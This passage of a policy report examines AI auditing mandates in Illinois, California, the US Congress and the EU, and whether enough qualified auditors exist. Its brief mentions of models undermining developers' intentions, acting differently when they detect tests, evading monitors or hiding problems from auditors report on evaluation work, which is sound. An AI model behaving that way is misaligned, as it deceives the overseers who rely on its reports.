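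SB 813 expressly does not require any AI company to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

Lawsuits may create some demand for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether the defendant had an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive, so a developer's lawyers might recommend one. But the agency has until 2028 to identify the standards, and an audit that found problems could help the plaintiff.

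An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. It would have set up a state commission to publish two kinds of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the agency draws on existing standards to choose auditors, and each applicant proposes its own methods. This should be cheaper to run and easier to update, but two IVOs could examine the same model in quite different ways, which would make their conclusions hard to compare.

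The companion law, AB 1405, requires some auditors to register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

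Registered auditors must avoid financial, business and employment ties that could reasonably impair their objectivity. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after finishing its audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor might be able to join the developer right after giving it a favourable report. Auditors and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. This is a reason for a 12-month ban, but it also means the ban would have been a real sacrifice for auditors and a reason for them to resist it.

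Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the state's existing accountancy board would investigate complaints about them. This keeps accounting firms from answering to two regulators on the same points. It also gives them a small advantage over specialist evaluators, which must meet every new requirement.

Running the registry could be expensive for such a small profession. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered the lower figure through fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would be much harder for an evaluator with eight staff to afford than for a large accounting firm. Taxpayers may cover part of the cost, and the final version may be cheaper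 to run.

Neither law will help much with the first Illinois audits. California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins, and the registry can open a year later. After that, a developer could cite an auditor's status in California as evidence of competence, although Illinois doesn't have to accept it. A September 2026 executive order may add to California's policy on auditing, and an expert group is due to report in November.

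### The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of check

In July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to two committees on 23 July. The bill is far from becoming law, but it is the most detailed American plan for a market in frontier auditing.

The U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A start-up with annual revenue of $80 million that had spent $3 billion would need an audit under the federal bill, but not under Illinois law. Neither would cover a developer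 with no revenue, such as a well-funded company that hadn't yet released a product, even if its models were as dangerous as other developers' models.

Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit. As in Illinois, the auditor would need no licence, and the rules on competence, financial interests and fees are almost identical. Enforcement would be much stronger. The government could seek up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a developer that went 100 days without an audit could face a penalty of $100 million. Developers would also have to give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, unredacted copies of anything they published with redactions.

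Very large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO as well. The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which the compliance auditor doesn't do. It would send a report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finding before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to reply with its planned corrections, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether they were adequate.

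The IVO applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard would be difficult to apply because two competent IVOs could agree that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster and would speed up medical research, yet weigh the risk and the benefit differently. Regulations could narrow the disagreement, but the IVO would still be making something close to a political judgement.

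The government would have to approve every element of an applicant's plan, including its methods and staff qualifications, before licensing it as an IVO. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. These rules would give IVOs a reason to be strict that the Illinois law doesn't provide, but they could also discourage firms from applying.

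A licensed IVO must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to decide what this means for a firm whose fees come from AI developers. A very strict reading would rule out most consulting companies that help clients use AI, along with evaluators that sell products to developers. A loose reading would let firms that do substantial business in the industry verify its largest companies. Critics also worry that IVOs have an incentive to please the developers that choose them.

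The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs. Developers would not have to retain one until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", and if nobody qualified, the requirement would never start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, licensing regulations would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed in December 2027, the IVO requirement would start in December 2028, about a year after the annual audits began.

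But under the bill's text, one available IVO would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer already covered, even if that IVO had room for only one client and five developers needed an IVO. The year gives other organizations time to apply, and an IVO can subcontract parts of the work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. Still, the deadline doesn't depend on whether the market has enough capacity for every developer.

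The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry. Congress would learn of a shortage of IVOs or a wave of acquisitions from these reports, but GAO couldn't license more IVOs or pay to train them.

A June 2026 discussion draft went further and would have required all large frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Limiting this requirement to the very large developers reduces the number of IVOs needed, but a developer could then spend $9 billion on AI without an outsider having to judge whether its framework was adequate.

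The sponsors also intend the bill to override state laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, and they name SB 315 as an example. A firm that hires auditors for the Illinois market therefore risks Congress replacing the Illinois audits with federal ones that start later or that the firm can't get a licence to perform. To avoid duplication, Illinois may also let a developer comply with SB 315 by following a federal law that its state agency has recognised as having equivalent or stricter requirements, including on audits.

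### Should the government do the checking itself?

Supporters of IVOs argue that private firms can adapt more quickly than legislation. King writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill sets a goal without fixing detailed technical standards in law. The non-profit Fathom, which promotes IVOs, wants competing verifiers to improve their methods while answering to one public standard. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Private firms can also pay more than the civil service, which helps considerably when they compete with developers for staff.

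Another option is for the government to test the models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying their systems. Developers that don't comply could face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

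Government testers have strong advantages in testing for the most dangerous capabilities. They don't depend on developers for repeat business, and they can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor may never see. An authority that finds a serious fault itself could also stop a release without waiting for a private report and deciding whether to believe it.

Direct review faces its own shortage of experts, and a government that can't hire enough of them will either delay models or approve them after superficial tests. An administration may also pressure its staff to help a favoured company or hold up a rival. Private auditors offer some protection from this, provided political appointees don't control their licences too closely.

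The FRONTIER Act would also require government expertise. The Under Secretary's staff would have to judge every applicant's testing plan and could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Without its own experts, the government would have to rely on IVOs to judge which IVOs were competent. It would probably be better to use private firms for the routine work and keep enough government testers to repeat some of it.

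### Europe's Code has an exception for missing evaluators

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

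Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical experience and proper information security. This is an evaluation rather than a full audit, and the Code doesn't specify who should pay the evaluators.

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found no one qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the signatory must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why it used no outside evaluators.

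Excusing developers who search for a qualified evaluator and find none is a sensible way to keep a shortage of evaluators from stopping all releases, but it weakens the demand that would help end the shortage. A developer might offer $50,000 for two weeks of difficult biosecurity testing and receive no suitable applications because the offer was poor. The AI Office would need to notice this from the paperwork. An evaluator deciding whether to hire two more biologists can't count on the Code to bring in enough work to cover their salaries.

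Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This could give evaluators a client other than the developers, though the Act doesn't require the Commission to award any particular number of contracts. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, so it's too early to know how strictly it will treat a developer that looks for an outside evaluator and doesn't find one.

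### Few high-risk systems need an outside body

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers must carry out a conformity assessment before they sell such a system. Most providers of these standalone systems can do the assessment themselves, which limits the market for outside auditors.

Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are the main exception. Their providers need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such systems, if they haven't fully applied the recognised technical standards or if none exist. Providers that apply the standards in full may choose to assess their own systems. Better standards could therefore reduce the amount of compulsory outside auditing, even though they make each audit easier.

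AI in products such as medical devices falls under the existing rules for those products. If a device already needs approval from a notified body, the AI is assessed as part of that approval. Most of this work will probably go to established certification companies, which already have the clients and are designated as notified bodies. The rules create little work for firms that specialise in testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks.

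The EU has also postponed the requirements. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later. A start-up that had hired assessors for August 2026 now has to find other work for them or pay them to wait. By contrast, New York City has required bias audits of hiring software for several years.

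### The White House Accord has no legal force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

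The accord could still produce paid work before any of the laws do. A company that has publicly promised to use an external auditor will find it awkward to have none a year later, especially since its competitors made the same promise. But an existing financial auditor could do a narrow review of internal controls without testing any models. The accord's value to the public will depend on how much companies ask their auditors to examine, and evaluators will benefit only if companies hire them.

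### How much paid work is guaranteed?

Illinois's SB 315 requires each covered developer to have an auditor but doesn't specify a level of assurance. If six developers met the threshold, together they would spend about $6 million a year on AAL-2 audits but only $1.8 million to $3.6 million on AAL-1 audits, and a narrow check of paperwork could cost even less. The requirement may therefore not generate enough spending to support several specialised firms.

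The FRONTIER Act would create more work if it passed. If the same six developers bought $1 million compliance audits and four of them also needed continuous assessment by an IVO at $4 million a year, roughly the level of AAL-3, they would spend a total of $22 million a year. The IVO contracts would be more useful for planning than a series of one-off audits, because the obligation lasts as long as the developer remains very large.

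California gives auditors a state credential and charges them a registration fee, but does not guarantee them clients. Under the EU's Code, auditors are assured of work only when a developer finds a qualified one and no exception applies. Notified bodies will earn fees from high-risk conformity assessments, mostly for products and a few biometric systems. The White House Accord does not guarantee auditors any work.

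Illinois's only means of encouraging firms to enter the auditing market is a 2028 deadline. The EU's Code does nothing to increase the supply of evaluators, but it excuses developers when there aren't enough. California's designation and registration schemes could make competent auditors easier to find, though neither funds auditor training.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to matching its requirements to the supply of assessors, because it waits for the first IVO to be licensed and has GAO review the market each year. But it has no direct way to slow down if only one IVO ever gets a licence. The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds so that fewer developers need an IVO, but only on the basis of which developers present catastrophic risk, not because assessors are scarce.

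## Are there enough independent auditors to carry out the mandates?

There are probably enough independent specialists to give every frontier developer a limited audit each year, but far too few to keep several full teams inside each one. Accounting and certification firms could fairly soon supply staff to check paperwork and procedures. The shortage of people who can test the AI models and their safeguards will be harder to fix.

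### A few hundred people

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated from public information about the main organisations that perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had far fewer resources.

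These figures total only about 140 to 170 people, so the rest of the "few hundred" must work for the American center and for evaluators whose headcounts aren't in the estimate. Well over half of those 140 to 170 people work for one British government institute.

Later figures don't change the estimate much. METR had around 35 employees in summer 2026, according to Business Standard. Apollo Research planned to hire more people in the second half of the year, though some would be policy and national security staff.

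Many of these people are not available to audit a developer. Government institutes choose their own tests and have no duty to take on a company's annual audit. Some staff at private evaluators are managers, fundraisers or researchers who develop new tests.

### How much work is one audit?

A simple calculation can compare the need for auditors with the supply, both measured in person-years (the work one person does in a year).

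- Need = number of developers × person-years per developer
- Supply = qualified staff × share of their time free for audits × share without a disqualifying conflict of interest

Two recent arrangements give realistic figures for the work per developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR has six employees inside Anthropic, which will be six person-years assuming they stay for a full year.

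The table below compares these with smaller and larger jobs. The figures for the three assurance levels are Brundage and colleagues' rough prices divided by $460,000, the yearly cost per person that AVERI planned for. Experienced evaluators may cost more, in which case the same price would buy less work.

| Work at each developer | Person-years per developer | Person-years for ten developers |
|---|---|---|
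| One tester for three weeks | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| AAL-1 audit costing $300,000–600,000 | 0.7–1.3 | 7–13 |
| Six people for four months (Apollo at OpenAI) | 2 | 20 |
| AAL-2 audit costing $1 million | 2.2 | 22 |
| Six people for a year (METR at Anthropic) | 6 | 60 |
| AAL-3 audit costing $4 million | 8.7 | 87 |
| Four teams of six for a year | 24 | 240 |

In the smallest job, a single METR researcher exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring software in three weeks. One skilled person can therefore find serious problems quickly, but can't say much about the parts of the company she didn't examine.

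If ten developers each used one evaluator with a team like Apollo's or METR's, they would need 20 to 60 person-years of work annually, and the evaluations would cover only a limited set of questions. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. If all four assessors sent teams as large as Apollo's for four months, OpenAI alone would use eight person-years, and ten such developers would use 80.

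The supply is harder to estimate because nobody publishes how evaluators divide their time or how many of their staff have conflicts. The three cases below are guesses that show how much the answer could vary.

| Case | Qualified staff | Time free for audits | Without a disqualifying conflict | Person-years available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 25% | 60% | 15 |
| Middle | 150 | 40% | 80% | 48 |
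| High | 300 | 50% | 90% | 135 |

The middle case assumes 150 qualified people at private evaluators, enough for 24 engagements the size of Apollo's or eight the size of METR's. The figure of 150 may be generous, since METR and Apollo together have fewer than about 70 staff in all roles. The high case also counts government staff as if developers could hire them.

The depth of the audit matters most. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-3 multiplies the need by about seven to thirteen. Between the low and high cases, the number of qualified staff varies by a factor of three, their free time by two, and the share without conflicts by one and a half. Covering six developers instead of ten would cut the need by 40%. A legislature could therefore create or remove a shortage by changing the level of assurance it requires, without changing which companies must comply.

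A single evaluator would reach its limit much sooner. If METR's six people at Anthropic all came from its 25 technical staff, they would be almost a quarter of that staff. Teams of that size at four developers would leave METR one technical employee for all its other work. Apollo's team at OpenAI is probably about a third of the company, judging by its January headcount.

### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

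Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, welcomed Anthropic's arrangement with METR but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

Krell worries most about the amount of material. METR's six-person team can read internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, but it also has to design its own tests. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up, and to miss things in areas it never reaches. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

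John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic. He hoped other developers would give outsiders the same access, because a model that escapes its developer's control is also a business risk. He praised the openness of the arrangement but did not address whether six people were enough.

Six people can do a thorough job if the question is narrow. Apollo will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' intentions:

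- training did not encourage such behaviour
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it

Splitting 24 months of work among four claims gives each claim six months of one person's time, much more than a typical outside test has had. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Its findings won't show whether thieves could steal a model or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

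Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic than Krell about the number of auditors, at least for modest audits. They think every frontier developer could probably get an audit at the lower assurance levels, provided the field recruits from outside existing evaluators. But they agree that evaluators couldn't immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest levels.

The calculation supports their view of AAL-1. Ten such audits need at most 13 person-years, which is within even the low estimate of supply. Ten AAL-2 audits would be possible under the middle estimate but not the low one. Krell is right about audits of a whole company in which the auditors take little on trust, because ten AAL-3 audits would require almost twice the middle estimate of supply.

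### Compliance auditors will be easier to find

An experienced financial auditor can do much of the compliance audit that Illinois requires. She can sample release decisions, compare the date of a safety test with the date of the launch, and ask whether the executive who signed the approval had the power to refuse it. She would still need some training to understand the test records.

Suppose each compliance audit needs four such auditors for three months and one frontier specialist for one month. Ten developers would need ten person-years from accountants or certifiers and less than one person-year from specialists. A large accounting firm could probably move ten people from other work easily if the business was attractive enough.

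Developers can also hire established firms to audit their ordinary computer security, and some already do. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems, is a mature business. According to Brundage and colleagues, checks for weaknesses peculiar to AI are much less developed. These include checks on how well a company protects a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Someone who stole them could run a copy of the model.

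Without specialists, though, a poor test may go unnoticed. An accountant can establish that staff tested whether a model can help make a pathogen, and that the model passed. But it takes a biologist to notice that the questions were too easy, and the accountant may not know to consult one.

Specialists can't easily replace one another either. Suppose ten developers each need a biosecurity expert for three months, a total of 2.5 person-years. If the field has only five suitable experts, they can supply 1.6 person-years under the middle case's assumptions about free time and conflicts. Biosecurity experts would be in short supply even though the overall supply was large enough. Counting audit firms would hide the shortage further, since ten firms could all plan to hire the same five people.

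### Why the specialist pool grows slowly

METR still struggles to recruit, even though its job postings have offered up to $503,000 a year. Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview.

Developers compete for the same researchers. OpenAI advertised a safety research job for $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The top of METR's range is higher, so low salaries alone can't explain its difficulty hiring. Developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit can't, and the chance to change a model directly instead of writing a report about it. But METR may simply want skills that very few people have.

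Training new hires also takes time away from audits at first. Suppose an evaluator with 40 staff hires 20 more, and each newcomer needs a day a week from an experienced colleague for six months. The training would take two person-years, as much as Apollo's whole pilot at OpenAI. If a law takes effect soon after it passes, evaluators may therefore still be busy training the people they hired for it.

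People at METR used to think that developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI are letting evaluators work inside their companies, staffing has become a tighter limit. Developers still control how efficiently those staff can work. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who face strict limits on how often they can query a model, and developers who swap in a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluators. A developer could fix such problems for much less than it costs to train another expert.

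#### Shares and past jobs

Many of the people best able to examine a frontier developer have worked for one, and they may still own shares. Brundage and colleagues say that excluding all shareholders could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Someone who left a developer recently could also work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

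A former OpenAI engineer who wants to become an auditor might need months to sell her shares. A legislature that wants strict limits on auditors' shareholdings should allow for this delay, or qualified people will miss the first round of audits.

A conflict of interest with one company doesn't always disqualify someone from auditing another. An engineer who owns OpenAI shares might still be able to audit Google, but she could profit if a harsh report delayed Google's next model. A rule that only barred auditors from owning shares in the company they audit would miss this conflict. Barring them from owning shares in any frontier developer would address it but leave fewer eligible auditors.

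#### Security

Evaluators must protect the developers' secrets they hold. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key and used it to spend $600,000 of free AI model credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The key gave access only to already public models. In May other attackers probed METR's systems, perhaps looking for a way to reach frontier models. METR has since hired a head of security and is recruiting more security staff.

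Security work is necessary, but it doesn't produce any audits. Three security specialists would make up 7.5% of a 40-person evaluator's staff and a negligible share of a large accounting firm's. Export controls may also limit staffing by preventing foreign citizens from seeing some technical information. At AAL-4, some auditors may need government security clearances, which can take months to get.

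#### Everyone wants the same month

Outside tests have been short partly because they came late. Until recently, companies called in outsiders only after they had finished training a model and were about to launch it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical example, an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for the July 2026 system card.

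Annual totals don't show the effect of these deadlines. Suppose a firm has 12 auditors and each audit needs six of them for a month. The firm could do 24 audits a year if developers spread their requests evenly. But if three developers want to launch in the same month, either one has to wait or each gets four auditors instead of six. The firm could hire six more auditors to cover busy months, but it would also have to pay them in quiet ones.

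Evaluators can currently decline work, and Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators choose assignments partly by how dangerous a system might be and how much they could learn from examining it. Under a mandate, even a developer with an ordinary product and a well-understood model would have to find an auditor, who may have to turn down a riskier job to do the audit.

Embedded teams spread the work over more of the year and can examine a model during training. They also make it easier to examine systems that a company uses internally and may never release. But they tie up specialists for months, so an evaluator with two embedded teams may have nobody left for an urgent request elsewhere.

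### Should governments employ the auditors?

Governments could employ more evaluators themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to show how other industries divide the work. The regimes include aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants.

For each industry, they rated factors such as how much harm outsiders could suffer, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in industries that rated high on these factors. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies collect evidence alongside the companies' own staff and make the final judgement themselves.

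Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the tests most important to safety, especially those that require access to an AI model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit governance and security and test models through the ordinary interface. This would reserve scarce government specialists for the tests where a conflict of interest or a leak would do the most harm.

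Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit AI, as it does for nuclear safety and life sciences, though they call their staffing figures rough first approximations. Their comparison shows who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so it can't prove that public auditors would be better for AI.

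Britain's institute has 100 or more technical staff, which is fairly close to that scale. The American center is much smaller, although the US has most of the developers that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would cover.

The small number of companies in the industry is an advantage for governments. A public agency usually can't hire or shrink quickly, which is a serious problem if it has to inspect thousands of factories. This matters less with ten developers, because the agency can plan a permanent team for each one.

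Pay will be a bigger problem than it is in nuclear safety. Stein and colleagues used a salary of $122,000 for an American nuclear cybersecurity analyst, and METR's highest advertised salary is about four times that. The comparison is inexact because the first figure is typical and the second is a maximum, but few civil service pay scales could match METR's.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligence. They cite the difficulty of hiring specialists and the danger of giving a single institution too much power over AI.

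A government adds to the supply of qualified people only if it recruits from outside the field, perhaps from weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies, whose staff already have clearances and may prefer to stay in public service. Hiring 50 people from METR, Apollo and their competitors leaves the total unchanged. Countries can also share some of the work. In July 2025 the UK, Japan, Singapore and six other members of an international network of government institutes announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents.

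### Subcontractors, academics and automation

Subcontracting is the quickest way to use scarce specialists more fully. An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire a biosecurity evaluator for six weeks. The evaluator could then do the same job for another firm. Specialists would spend a larger share of their time on audits because the lead firm would handle the contracts, interviews and final report, but the number of specialists would stay the same.

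Subcontracting can also blur responsibility. The firm that signs the report may not understand the technical work, and it might be a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors a good reason to ask how a subcontractor reached its conclusions.

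Universities could supply many more auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. If 200 academics each spent one day a week on audits, they would provide 40 person-years, almost doubling the middle estimate of supply.

Two hundred academics working one day a week would probably provide much less than the work of 40 full-time auditors. An academic on that schedule can reproduce a test or review a method, but can't easily follow a training run that changes every day. The auditor would also have to vet all 200, and each of them is another person who could leak a secret. Some graduate students will want jobs at the developers they examine. Academics seem most useful for separate technical tasks that don't require the most sensitive material.

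Accreditation works more slowly and might reduce the supply of auditors at first, since some people who now do evaluations would fail or not apply. Brundage and colleagues want a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, plus further qualifications for specialties such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work and gain experience. Courses for the basic qualification would be especially useful to accountants who want to enter the field, because they could learn which questions to pass to a specialist.

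An accreditation scheme would also make the supply of auditors easier to count. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing reports at least quarterly on how much audit capacity exists and how quickly it is growing. A legislature could use these reports to set a realistic start date for a mandate, particularly if they listed each specialty separately. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners.

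Automation could change the calculation more than any of these, because it reduces the work in each audit. AI tools could search Krell's internal documents for decisions that contradict a company's policy, or summarise records that are too sensitive to hand over. Other software can check whether the model that customers use still behaves like the one the auditor tested. If such tools halved the work of a six-person team, auditing ten developers would take 30 person-years a year instead of 60, and there could be enough auditors for that under the middle estimate.

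Brundage and colleagues expect automation to cut costs, but they think auditors may need to spend more on computing as risks grow, which could cancel the savings. An auditor may also have to use one developer's model to examine another's, or even the model under examination. If that model hides problems, it might leave them out of its summaries.

Deception is also hard to catch with automated tests. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, UA.News reports. A program can therefore run the same test ten thousand times and get a reassuring answer every time. A specialist still has to work out whether the model detected the test, and design another one if it did.

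## What happened where audits were required before enough auditors existed?

Audit firms appeared fairly quickly where clients could not do business without an audit. Governments still postponed or suspended the requirement in two of the four cases below, and a shortage of assessors was the main reason in only one of those two.

| Mandate | Auditors | Clients | Who pays | What the authorities did next |
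|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: bias audits of hiring software, from July 2023 | Any independent auditor; no licence needed | Employers that use such software; total unknown | Employer or software vendor | The city agreed to most of a state review's recommendations for better enforcement |
| EU: annual audits of very large platforms, first reports in late 2024 | Firms including EY and KPMG | About two dozen platforms and search engines | Platform | Kept the requirement |
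| EU: medical-device certification under a 2017 regulation | 18 certifiers in 2020, 50 in 2024 | Manufacturers with about 28,500 applications by February 2025 | Manufacturer | Extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 |
| US: cybersecurity certification of defence contractors | Just over 110 firms in August 2026 | About 80,000 contractors | Contractor | Suspended third-party certification in July 2026 |

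### New York employers could decide the law didn't cover them

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, when there were no licences or agreed qualifications for bias auditors.

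The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity, so an employer with a poor ratio can keep using the tool.

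According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how to get access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect. This leaves much up to the auditor, so two auditors could both satisfy the law at the same employer after doing very different amounts of work.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers where they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have concluded that their tool fell outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. If recruiters can overrule the software's ranking,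 the employer can argue that it needs no audit, and a job applicant has no way to check that claim.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that expects a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture.

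For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. These are problems with the quality of supply, which more auditors would not have solved.

The number of auditors doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. If each had taken two people a month, about six people could have done them all. Automation would have let the same number of auditors do more. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that its authors' audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline compliance with the law. Weak demand was therefore the bigger problem, though a shortage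 of good auditors might have appeared if many more clients had sought audits.

The city did little to increase demand. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. Relying on employers to disclose this information mostly identifies those that are trying to comply.

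RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Adopting them could bring auditors more clients, particularly if the agency starts asking employers to justify claims that the law doesn't cover them.

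### Europe's largest platforms found auditors quickly

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they are meeting their obligations under the Act, such as assessing the risks their services create. The European Commission publicly names each of these services, of which there are only about two dozen, so a provider can't avoid the audit by quietly deciding that its service isn't covered.

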